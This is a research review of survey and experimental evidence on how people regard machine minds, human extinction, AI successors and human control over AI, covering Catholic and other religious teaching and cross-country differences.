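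Many people may be certain that machines have no minds. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) showed people a photograph of a woman and described her either as a pharmacy worker or as an advanced robot working in a pharmacy. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated her consciousness and soul at 8.6 when they thought she was human and 1.7 when they thought she was a robot. In another experiment, people rated a robot equally low on qualities like these, including empathy, after reading that it would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". People may not believe a survey's claim that a machine has a mind, just as they may not believe a claim that it is a better judge.

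Experts in one survey were much less doubtful. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports forecasts from 67 specialists in fields such as AI, philosophy and forecasting. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle and a 65% chance that one will have been created by 2100. People who think digital minds are likely or important may have been more willing to take part. Participants also expected the public to disagree substantially about whether such minds exist.

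If doubt is the main cause, evidence or argument should reduce the bias, and there is some sign that it can. De Freitas and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who were told that robots could have minds were more comfortable with robots working in a shop (5.1 out of 10, against 3.9) and more interested in having one as a companion (3.5 against 1.9). They also felt more strongly that robots blur the line between humans and machines. But these robots were serving customers, and a person who would rather be served by a robot with a mind might be more alarmed at being governed by one, since a ruler with feelings may also have interests of its own.

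People may also doubt that machines have minds partly because of bias. In another of the experiments, people who read that robots did dangerous work became less willing to believe that the robots could understand they were being harmed. De Freitas and colleagues compare this to the way people who eat meat play down the minds of the animals they eat. If people deny that machines have minds because it is convenient, proof that some machines have minds may change fewer opinions than the video experiment suggests.

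Doubt about machine sentience does not seem to fully explain people's reluctance, which persists even when a question tells them that the machine is sentient. *Digital Minds* describes a 2021 survey by Martínez and Winter in which only about a third of US adults accepted or leaned towards making sentient AI systems legal persons, with rights or interests that the law protects. Some of the others may have rejected the premise, and some may have been willing to protect sentient machines in another way. Still, most respondents did not endorse this legal protection, which is a far smaller concession than political authority.

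### How bad the end of humanity would be

Someone who thinks that humans must always control the long-run future should regard human extinction as a special kind of loss, worse than the sum of the deaths it involves. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people see it that way, with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three outcomes:

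- A: no catastrophe
- B: a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population
- C: a catastrophe that kills everyone

Nearly everyone would rank them in that order. The researchers then asked which difference is greater, that between A and B or that between B and C. If the number of deaths matters most, the first difference is greater, since it involves 80% of humanity and the second only the remaining 20%. If losing humanity's entire future matters most, the second is greater, because people can recover from B but not from C. Schubert and colleagues say that people who choose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

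They randomly gave each participant one of five versions. The first was the basic question, the second replaced people with zebras, and in the third the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The fourth added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and the fifth added that if humanity survived, even after the 80% catastrophe, it would have a very long and happy future without war or crime. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, excluding the 8% to 22% of each group who did not rank A best and C worst.

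| Version | UK (1,251 people) | US (855 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Only about one person in five thought of extinction as uniquely bad without a prompt, which suggests that when people think about the end of humanity, they mostly think about those who would die. The rest were not necessarily indifferent to extinction, since they were comparing it with the death of 80% of humanity. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad.

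The zebra version supports this. People were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the species was zebras rather than humans, probably because they felt less for the individual animals. In the sterility version, nobody died in the catastrophe, and nearly half the British participants then found extinction uniquely bad. The rise among Americans was smaller and not statistically significant.

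Describing the future as wonderful changed answers the most. Whether people found extinction uniquely bad therefore depended heavily on what would be lost, as it would if they were judging outcomes. Someone who treated the survival of the species as an absolute rule would give the same answer whatever the future held. Some of the 23% and 19% may think that way. Others probably just considered the long term readily, as did 28 people in another sample whose main cause was reducing the risk of human extinction. When asked the basic question, 86% of those 28 found extinction uniquely bad.

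These experiments do not ask about successors. In the version that describes a happy future, that future is human, and extinction also means that "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Participants therefore could not choose between the survival of human beings and the survival of their knowledge and culture, though machines could preserve knowledge and culture after humans were gone. Someone who answered that extinction was uniquely bad might have been objecting to the loss of the culture, the happiness or the people themselves.

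### Would people accept machines as successors?

Some people imagine that machines could one day inherit the world from humans, perhaps after a peaceful decline in which people stopped having children. A survey of public opinion on this would have to ask whether it would be bad for humans to disappear and whether a flourishing machine civilisation would make up for it.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether it would be good or bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, between 21% and 27% said it would be neither, and between 6.5% and 9% said it would be good.

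That last group is the closest this research comes to finding a minority that welcomes the end of human dominance, but the question did not mention machines taking over. People who called extinction good may have been thinking of the benefit to wildlife or an end to human suffering, and people who called it bad might still welcome AI successors. The share who would welcome AI successors could therefore be higher or lower than 9%.

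People's reasons for thinking extinction bad suggest that some might be open to machines succeeding humanity. The strongest reasons were that all human progress would be lost, that extinction would break a duty to protect future generations, and that people would die in pain. A machine civilisation that preserved human knowledge would at least partly address the first concern. A peaceful decline would address the third, although participants on average thought extinction bad whether or not it involved suffering. The duty to future generations would be harder to satisfy because people would have to see machines as descendants, and the research on substratism makes it doubtful that they could.

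Like the people who approved a slightly risky wheat, Americans weighed the risk of human extinction against other concerns. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another sample ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority.

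People may be doing less of this weighing than their answers suggest. In a further experiment, the researchers first asked people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This made the scale of extinction more obvious, and the median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%. Yet people gave extinction no more priority over other issues than before. Their ranking of public problems seems fairly settled and does not seem to follow from the probabilities they state.

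No known survey properly addresses the second question, whether a machine civilisation could make up for the loss of humanity. The closest surveys measure what people expect AI to do. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 48% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. At least 5% must have agreed with both, presumably because they expected people to lose control through carelessness or to use AI to destroy themselves. Neither statement covers whether it would be acceptable for humanity to be replaced.

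A better question would leave out the features that nearly everyone objects to. It could describe a future in which people choose to have fewer children until none are left, nobody suffers, and conscious machines carry on human art and science and live better lives than people do now. The alternative would be that humans continue much as they are. People who still preferred the human future would be valuing human beings as such. Researchers could also vary whether the machines are conscious, to find out how much of the resistance comes from doubt that anyone would be there to enjoy the future.

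### From human lives to human command

Suppose an AI governs a country and always puts humans first. It gives scarce medicine to a person before it repairs a machine, and it never lets the interests of digital minds outweigh those of people. Someone whose only commitment is that human lives matter most has no reason to object, and might even prefer this government to a human one that neglected its hospitals. Anyone who still objects must have some other reason.

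One such reason is distrust. People may think that only humans can be relied on to care about humans, so keeping control is the best way to protect human lives. This worry is sensible, especially for species-relativists, who would expect an AI to favour its own kind. But if control is a means of protection, a long record of good conduct by machines could weaken the case for it. The risk from AI must also be compared with the risk from human rulers, who have often shown little regard for human lives.

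Other people may believe that governing themselves is part of living well, so that material comfort can't make up for having no say in their own affairs. Religious teaching about human dignity can support a similar view. This is the strongest link between valuing humans and demanding that they rule, because on this view a ruler who took away self-government could not be putting humans first. But the view doesn't depend on ranking humans above other beings. Someone who thought chimpanzees were the moral equals of people could believe just as firmly that people should govern themselves.

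A third possibility is that people think it degrading for a superior being to obey an inferior one. Species-absolutists might feel this most strongly. But in ordinary life, authority often has little to do with whose life matters more. A president will follow a bodyguard's orders during an attack without thinking the bodyguard is more important.

We can't tell from the rescue dilemmas which of these reasons people hold, or how many people hold any of them. Researchers could test this by asking people to choose between two governments, one of humans who sometimes neglect human welfare and one of machines that reliably put it first. People who cared only about human lives should choose the machines, if they believed the description. Researchers could then replace the machines with an equally benevolent human dictator whom nobody could remove. People who rejected both the machines and the dictator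 would be defending self-government, while those who rejected only the machines would be objecting to rule by something that is not human.

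## What religions teach about human control and what believers do

Many religions teach that God gave people responsibility for the world. Someone who believes this may think that people have no right to hand it to a machine, however well the machine would govern. Religious teaching is therefore a likely place to find a demand for human control that no benefit could outweigh, and the Catholic Church has come closest to making one. But a church's teaching is evidence of what its leaders think is right, and its members may not know it, agree with it or follow it.

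### Decisions that the Pope says nobody should delegate

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, a papal letter that is one of the Church's most authoritative forms of teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) dates the signing to May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, an earlier pope's letter on the rights of industrial workers.

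On October 30, Leo XIV summarised his position for a meeting at the Vatican and referred his listeners to particular paragraphs of the encyclical (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026).

| Paragraphs | What Leo draws from them |
|---|---|
| 64 | The world needs effective international institutions to protect the common good |
| 71–72 and 161 | The benefits of AI, such as medical treatment and knowledge, should reach everyone, especially people in need |
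| 97 and 104 | People are responsible for guiding and changing the uses of AI, and for refusing them when necessary |
| 99 | AI systems have no body or experiences, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean |
| 110 | AI must be "disarmed" |
| 198–200 | Decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always stay under effective, informed and responsible human control |

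The last row contains the absolute rule, which Leo introduces by saying that people must never delegate certain decisions. Leo reasons that killing someone or locking them up is a moral act, so whoever decides on it should understand what it means for the person who suffers it and be able to answer for it afterwards. A machine that has never felt pain or borne responsibility can do neither, however accurate its calculations. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who heads the Pontifical Academy for Life, takes the same view in the Rome Call for AI Ethics' *Archbishop Pegoraro*, calling AI a precious aid that "cannot decide on its own what is right". Greater accuracy would not remove this objection, so the rule has the consequence insensitivity that researchers look for in a protected value.

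One reply is that the people who chose and installed a machine can answer for its decisions, as a hospital answers for its equipment. Leo's condition that control be informed partly meets this point, because an official who approves verdicts without understanding them can answer for using the system but hardly for any particular verdict. Still, if the machine convicted far fewer innocent people than human judges do, the Catholic rule would require society to accept more wrongful convictions so that a person made each decision. Whether people would accept those extra convictions shows whether they treat the rule as absolute or treat human judgement as a means to good verdicts.

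The argument from experience also depends on a claim about machines that could be false of some future system. But Catholic teaching has a second foundation, which no discovery about machines could refute. According to the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas*, a short summary of the encyclical, human beings have inviolable rights and intrinsic dignity because they are the image of God.

### What the Catholic rule permits

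Leo's encyclical restricts some uses of AI but does not reject the technology as a whole. The Vatican's summary describes technological development as an expression of human creativity, and Leo regards access to its benefits as a matter of justice. The list of things he forbids people to delegate to AI leaves out most of what they use it for, including work, study and medical advice, so a Catholic who asks a chatbot for such help every day is not breaking the rule.

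Even in the areas Leo singles out, the rule allows some use of machines. He says both that people must never delegate a decision and that it must stay under human control, and the first requirement is stricter. He gives the example of someone whose name goes onto a list of suspects or into a border-control database, and who may then count as only a piece of data. If an AI marks a traveller as suspicious, a human is still in control when a border officer examines the reasons and can reject them, but not when the mark alone keeps the traveller out. An officer who confirms hundreds of marks a day without reading them is a harder case, because that control is nominal and Leo asks for control that is effective and informed.

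His demands on weapons are firmer. He encouraged governments meeting in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

Leo also opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personality, partly because he thinks legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a faceless entity. A lawyer might answer that the law could recognise an AI as a person and still make its owner pay for any damage. That would address his worry about responsibility, but not his more basic claim that machines are tools and not persons.

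None of this directly addresses a machine that governs well. Leo says that a reliable system serving people is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. His comparison leaves out a system that is powerful, reliable and kind, which is the case that matters most for the claim that people would refuse machine rule on any terms. The Vatican's summary comes closer in saying that AI "cannot and should not assume a role of responsibility and supremacy over human intelligence", which would rule out a machine government even if everyone prospered under it.

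Leo inherited most of this position. He reminded his audience in October that Pope Francis had told G7 leaders in June 2024 that nobody should entrust a machine with the choice to take a human life. In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence, which taught that only humans, not machines, are moral agents. According to a commentary on the encyclical, also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, *Antiqua et Nova* warned against autonomous weapons and called for several levels of society to share in regulating AI. The main advance since then, according to the commentary, is the encyclical's scope and authority, because a papal encyclical carries much more weight than a note from Vatican departments.

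### Stewardship and accountability in other traditions

Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, base a similar rule on the idea of stewardship. Their public-policy arm published an evangelical statement of principles on AI in 2019. The statement rejects any use of technology to usurp the dominion and stewardship that God entrusted solely to humanity. It accepts that AI might reduce deaths in war, but requires human oversight or review of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. In a 2023 resolution, the denomination asked members neither to embrace AI uncritically nor to reject it out of fear.

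Human control can be harder to give up if it is a form of stewardship than if it is a right. People can usually waive their rights, so a population that wanted a machine government might be free to choose one. Stewards look after something that belongs to someone else, so they have no authority to give it away, even if they all agree. But they must also answer for how well they do the job, and a believer could argue that a good steward would hand a task to a machine that does it better, as long as people could take the task back.

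Many Muslims likewise understand the Qur'an's description of humanity as God's *khalifa*, or deputy, on earth as a form of stewardship. In a famous Jewish story from the Talmud, a rabbi disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually clean. He calls on heaven for support, and a voice from heaven declares that he is right. The others overrule him anyway, because the law "is not in heaven" and the majority of the sages must settle it. The story concerns religious law and is not a ruling about AI, but the principle that the sages keep the right to decide, even against a voice that knows the answer, would also apply to a superior machine.

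Buddhist ethics usually starts from the relief of suffering, and most schools have no creator who put humans in charge. A Buddhist objection to machine authority is therefore more likely to depend on what the machine does to people and other living beings. This makes it closer to a judgement about outcomes, although Buddhists disagree about how far good results can justify an action.

Representatives of several of these religions have signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which the Pontifical Academy for Life launched in 2020. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and Buddhist and other leaders signed in Hiroshima in 2024. Its principles include transparency, reliability and accountability, which means that some person always takes responsibility for what a machine does. It does not list decisions that only humans may make. Microsoft and IBM were among the first to sign, which suggests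 that its demands were not very burdensome for companies that sell AI. The signatures show that these religious leaders could accept the principles, but because the text began at the Vatican, they are weak evidence of what each religion would insist on by itself.

Leo's rule about life, freedom and force is the most clearly absolute of these teachings. The Southern Baptist statement is nearly as strict about war and humanity's place in creation. The Rome Call is much less demanding than either.

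### Practicing Christians trust AI and worry about it

Barna, an American company that studies religion, surveyed 1,514 US adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. It usually counts people as practicing Christians if they call their faith very important and have been to church in the past month. In the adult survey, 44% of practicing Christians used AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all US adults and 29% of non-practicing Christians. At work, 39% of practicing Christians and 26% of all adults used it that often.

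Faith may not cause this difference. Practicing Christians could differ from other Americans in age, income or occupation, any of which could affect how often they use AI. They used it mostly for everyday tasks such as looking things up. About a third had asked it about the Bible or for spiritual guidance in the past month.

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports how much people would trust AI's advice in different parts of life and what worried them about its role in religion.

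| | Practicing Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI with feeling happy and content | 56% | 11% |
| Would trust AI with having meaning or purpose | 54% | 6% |
| Would trust AI with building relationships | 53% | 8% |
| Would trust AI with growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |
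| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |

Many people counted in this table must both trust AI and worry about it. If 48% would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 83% worry that it will misread scripture, at least 31% do both. Similarly, at least 13% would trust it with their spiritual growth while worrying that it will act as a replacement for God. These views can be consistent, because the 48% includes people who would trust AI only "somewhat", and a person can take advice while checking it for mistakes. Some people may also feel able to use AI sensibly but worry about others who can't.

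A smaller group, 34% of practicing Christians, went further and agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 60% disagreed. The level of agreement is striking because Americans in general rank clergy among the occupations they least want to automate. Those who agreed may still want a human to lead the service or visit them in hospital.

Pastors explain official teaching to their congregations, yet they trust AI's advice far less than practicing Christians do. This gap is a reason for caution when inferring members' views from official teaching. The comparison isn't exact, because the pastors were all Protestant and some of the practicing Christians may not have been. Barna also did the research with Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and has a commercial interest in the subject.

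Protestant churchgoers gave somewhat more cautious answers to Lifeway Research's *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 1,200 people who attend services at least once a month. Lifeway, which belongs to the Southern Baptist Convention, carried it out in September 2025. It found that 61% agreed they were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, though only 30% agreed strongly. While 44% saw nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to help prepare a sermon, 43% disagreed.

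Churchgoers with evangelical beliefs were somewhat more wary of AI than others. Lifeway classed respondents as evangelical if they strongly agreed with four statements, including that the Bible is the highest authority for what they believe. Of this group, 67% were concerned about AI's influence, compared with 55% of other churchgoers. Still, 40% of evangelicals saw nothing wrong with pastors using AI to help prepare sermons, compared with 49% of the others.

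These questions are all about advice, worship and religious life, not whether a machine should have authority over anyone. A person who gets advice from AI can ignore it.

### Are religious people more open to machine advice?

Although religious leaders have warned about AI, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) found in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* that more religious people were consistently more open to asking a chatbot for moral advice. In two surveys of 695 Americans, they asked how religious people were, how often they prayed and attended services, and how often they sought moral advice from a chatbot.

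Religious people seem to seek more moral advice from AI mainly because they seek more moral advice in general. Zheng and colleagues asked about 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI, and a general habit of consulting such sources accounted for most of the link between religiosity and consulting AI. Seeing AI as a moral authority accounted for a smaller part. Most of these people may therefore treat a chatbot as one more adviser alongside friends and family, which is very different from accepting it as a ruler.

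The result is a correlation, and the method may exaggerate it. The questions about prayer, church attendance and advice all used a scale from "never" to "once a day or more", so people who tend to pick high answers would appear both more religious and more interested in advice. That can't fully explain the link, because it also appeared when people simply rated how religious they were. The samples were mostly Christian, with only four Muslims and four Jews in each, so the study provides almost no evidence about other faiths.

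By contrast, *God or the machine* (2026) reports evidence from two studies, including one of 411 religious Americans, linking stronger religiosity to negative attitudes to AI. The researchers examined several possible reasons, including the belief that God created people in his image and an aversion to "playing God". They suggest that people's social identity and their moral views about interfering with nature may affect this link.

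The two sets of results are compatible if religion affects people's attitudes to AI differently from their use of it. A devout person might see AI as a threat to human dignity and still ask it how to handle a quarrel with a brother. Many of Barna's respondents seem to both use AI and worry about it. Attitudes are probably the better guide to people's views on who should govern, since asking for advice gives up no control. But the study measured a general dislike of AI and did not test whether any benefit would overcome it.

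### Does thinking about God make people trust machines?

Religion might also make people more willing to accept machines by lowering their opinion of human beings. Karataş and Cutright (2023) tested this in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, which reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants. They prompted some participants to think about God, then measured how willing people were to consider a recommendation from AI instead of a person. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to investment funds and dental procedures.

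Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes some of the methods used in this research. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers also compared the choices of people who were closer to a place of worship with those of people who were farther away.

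Karataş and Cutright reported that people who had God in mind relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider those from AI. They proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so a human adviser seems less superior to a machine. They tested another explanation, that God and AI both seem mysterious, and found no support for it.

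Even in the original results, thinking about God only weakened people's preference for humans over machines. Cutright told Fuqua School of Business that a strong preference for humans shifted to "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations". The researchers also found a matching pattern in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who might use automated financial advisers. That comparison can't show that religion was the cause, because more and less religious people may differ in other ways.

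The experimental effect of thinking about God on reliance on AI has not replicated well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. They concluded that the evidence was "less compelling than the original paper purported". FORRT's replication database lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. In four of the five experiments, the correlation between thinking about God and relying on AI was 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 means thinking about God explained less than 0.1% of the differences in how much people relied on AI.

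Karataş and Cutright (2024), in *Reply to Moore et al*, suggest that the effect might depend on whether participants properly followed the instructions and on what they already thought of AI. Someone who writes a few careless words about God may not have thought about God, but devout people may take the writing task more seriously than others do. If researchers drop the careless answers about God and compare the rest with everyone who wrote about something else, they may end up comparing a more religious group with a less religious one. The experiment would then lose the main advantage of random assignment.

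Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, so an effect in real settings such as the dental clinic remains possible. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* gives some support to the first step of the explanation. In its two Japanese studies, with 168 and 120 participants, writing about God consistently made people feel smaller than writing about daily activities did. But feeling small is very different from trusting a machine, and the failed replications make the whole explanation doubtful. Briefly thinking about God probably has little or no effect on whether people take a machine's advice.

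The idea behind the experiments still helps explain why religion could lead believers either to insist on human control or to question it. Most of these traditions teach both that people have a special place in creation and that they are weak and prone to error. A believer who focuses on humanity's special place has a reason to keep machines out of power, while one who focuses on human weakness may wonder why fallible people should have the final say over a system that makes fewer mistakes.

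### What members would refuse

Official teaching is good evidence of what a religious institution will defend. The Vatican has diplomats and the attention of governments, and it already uses both to press for a ban on autonomous weapons. If a government proposed to let machines sentence defendants without human control, we could expect the Catholic Church to object, even if the machines became more accurate.

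Papal teaching is much weaker evidence of what Catholics themselves would refuse. The Church forbids artificial contraception in equally firm terms, and large majorities of American Catholics reject that teaching. In the nine-country survey on military AI, Italians, who are mostly Catholic, supported the rule against machines killing without human control about as strongly as the British, Germans and French did. Yet they were more accepting of a fully autonomous defence system than any of those three groups. Countries differ in many ways besides religion, but the survey gives no sign that papal teaching has made Italians stricter than their neighbours.

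The surveys can't show whether American believers treat human control over AI as non-negotiable, because few of their questions concern the decisions that the strictest teaching covers, such as prison sentences and lethal force. Neither Barna nor Zheng and colleagues asked about those decisions, and Lifeway questioned only Protestants. A churchgoer who trusts AI with their spiritual growth may still think it deeply wrong to let a machine send someone to prison.

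Believers sometimes refuse a machine outright when it takes a role they consider sacred. Zheng and colleagues mention an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of its launch after a public backlash. The people who complained objected to a machine in a priest's role, without waiting to find out whether its answers were any good. The website kept the chatbot and removed the title, a compromise that took nothing away from users.

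Even a religious institution's absolute rules can change. The Catholic Church condemned lending money at interest for centuries but later came to accept it. It had also long allowed the death penalty, but in 2018 Pope Francis revised the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its beliefs, to call the practice inadmissible.

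## How attitudes to human control differ between countries and cultures

If everyone treated human control as non-negotiable, people in Lagos, Stockholm and Beijing would refuse to give it up at similar rates. Large differences between countries would therefore show that many people do not treat it as an absolute. A minority in each country still could, because national averages can differ widely even when every country has such a minority. Similar answers everywhere would be weaker evidence than they seem, since people can agree for different reasons, and people almost anywhere will say "yes" to human control when the question involves no sacrifice.

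Some differences between countries come from the survey rather than from people's attitudes. The English word "control" can mean anything from monitoring something to dominating it, and a translator has to choose one meaning. People in some countries are more likely to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, while people in others tend to choose the middle of a scale. People also have different experiences of AI, so the term may bring to mind a chatbot in one country and a police camera in another, and some people have never heard of it.

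### A survey of 24 countries

In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) used provisional data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. Interviewers asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 12% had not heard of AI. Of the 33,803 who chose one or the other, 57% said "good".

The researchers sorted the countries into three groups by their people's values, leaving out opinions of AI.

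| Group | Countries | Said AI is good |
|---|---|---|
| Religious and traditional | Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia, Morocco | 65.7% |
| Mixed | Bolivia, Colombia, Guatemala, Ivory Coast, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa | 57.3% |
| Secular and individualist | Andorra, Canada, Greece, Japan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, Taiwan, Thailand, United States | 61.0% |

The groups differ by only eight points, though countries within each group differ substantially. The highest figure is also harder to interpret because fewer people in the religious group had an opinion, particularly in Indonesia and Egypt. In Morocco and Singapore, interviewers recorded nobody who had not heard of AI, probably more because of how they asked the question than because everyone had heard of it.

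The best predictor of whether a person called AI good or bad was whether they thought science and technology make the world better. This question was among the leading predictors in every country, and no other question was a leading predictor in nearly as many. Given one person who called AI good and one who called it bad, the researchers' full statistical model correctly identified the favourable one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the science question, one of 287, lowered this slightly, to 75%.

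Most people have no detailed knowledge of AI, so it makes sense that they judge it as the latest piece of technology. The link may also exist partly because the two questions are so alike. Flanders and Nungsari argue that the two attitudes are distinct, because AI raises worries about surveillance and delegated decisions that earlier technologies did not, and the strength of the link does vary. A typical step up in optimism about science went with a 14-point rise in favourable views of AI in the secular countries and an 8-point rise in the mixed ones. The religious countries had the most favourable views of AI but showed no clear link. A model trained on 23 countries and tested on the one left out did barely better than guessing in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

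Other values seem to have opposite links with attitudes to AI in different groups. Greater independence from religious and family authority went with liking AI more among moderately secular people, but with liking it less among people who trust institutions and join civic groups. The second result is only suggestive. Flanders and Nungsari guess that AI can represent either an escape from inherited authority or the handing of decisions to something nobody can hold to account.

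None of this measures the demand for human control. Someone might say AI is good for humanity because people are in charge of it, or bad because it threatens jobs. Two other findings are more relevant. People who were comfortable with experts making decisions tended to favour AI. In the secular countries, people who put more weight on personal autonomy and political participation were slightly less favourable, after the researchers adjusted for their other values. Both findings are consistent with the idea that some people dislike AI because they want a say, but the second effect is small, and the survey can't establish that it is weaker in other countries.

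### Control or connection

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked about control directly. They drew on a distinction from cultural psychology between people with an independent view of themselves, who see themselves as separate individuals acting on the world around them, and people with an interdependent view, who see themselves as connected to other people and their surroundings, which also act on them. The researchers expected the independent view to be associated with wanting control over AI and the interdependent view with wanting a connection to it.

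In the main study, 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants each read about one future AI, which might manage a home, help a team at work, teach, look after people's health, protect wildlife or run a factory line. They rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control what the AI does, and how important it was to feel a connection with it. They then picked one description of their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. The last two rows of the table show two of those choices.

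| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have autonomy, not little autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to deal with people on its own terms, not theirs | 20% | 20% | 52% |

The groups differed least on control. Group membership accounts for 5% of the variation in ratings of control, compared with 17% for connection and 33% for the nine choices taken together. European American and Chinese participants differed on control by about half a standard deviation, which is a real difference, but their ratings still overlapped a great deal. All three groups rated control well above the middle of the scale.

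Differences in how the two groups use rating scales can't easily explain the pattern. If Chinese participants tended to agree more with any statement, they would have rated both control and connection higher than the Americans did. If they preferred the middle of the scale, their rating of connection would have been closer to 3 than the Americans' was, but it was further away.

A bigger problem is that the Chinese participants were on average nine years younger than the European Americans, and 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The differences in preferences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but they warn that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure. They also don't know whether these preferences predict how people behave with a real AI.

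Most Chinese participants wanted an AI with autonomy, yet they rated control at 3.72 out of 5, so they evidently did not see the two as opposites. They may have wanted something like a manager's relationship with an employee who shows initiative but can still be overruled. African Americans wanted control almost as much as European Americans did but cared more about connection, so wanting a warmer relationship with a machine does not have to mean wanting less power over it. The 52% who would let the AI set the terms were not endorsing government by AI, because none of the scenarios involved governing people.

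### Are East Asians more at ease with machines?

A popular explanation for such differences is religious. In Shinto, Japan's native tradition, spirits can live in rocks, trees and tools. Ge and colleagues quote Kohei Ogawa as saying that in Japan "we can always see a deity inside an object." On this account, a thinking machine is not very strange to people who believe objects can have spirits, but it seems like an intrusion where religion sets humans apart from the rest of creation. Films seem to support this explanation. In the 2015 Japanese film *Sayonara*, an android reads poems to a dying woman, while Hollywood's androids are more likely to hunt humans.

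Some evidence suggests that attitudes differ by region. Ge and colleagues cite a study in which Germans and Americans took a more human-centred view of a humanoid robot's mind than Koreans and Japanese did. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 survey of 142 countries that found an East–West divide over machines that make decisions.

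But if animism were the reason, Japan would stand out, and it doesn't. In the World Values Survey, Japan's values put it in the same group as Sweden and the United States, and that group was less favourable to AI than the group of four mostly Muslim countries, although Islam is strictly monotheist. *Public Perception of AI* (2024), a survey of ten countries, found that 47% of Japanese respondents worried about AI taking their job, compared with an average of 48%. Japan was also not among the countries well above average in seeing AI as a tool for solving problems, which were China, South Korea and two Latin American countries, Brazil and Mexico.

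South Koreans are not all at ease with AI either. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a survey of eight countries, 61% of South Koreans expected AI to weaken personal relationships, compared with 34% to 50% of people elsewhere. The survey is old, but centuries-old traditions should have influenced attitudes in 2020 too. It also found that people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI. Unlike animism, recent economic growth could explain enthusiasm in both Brazil and China.

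Ge and colleagues' results don't support the claim, because they studied Chinese participants and measured how people see themselves, not whether they believe in spirits. A proper test would compare people within one country. The explanation would have some support if Japanese people who think objects can have a spirit were more willing to accept a machine's authority than Japanese people who don't. Even then, believing that a machine has a spirit is no reason to obey it, just as people who believe in river spirits still build dams.

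### Giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm

Surveys about replacing politicians come closest to measuring whether people would accept a machine's authority. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports that in 2019, a quarter of people in eight European countries said they would let AI make important decisions about running their country. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites that figure and adds that 70% wanted controls on digital technology to prevent harm to society.

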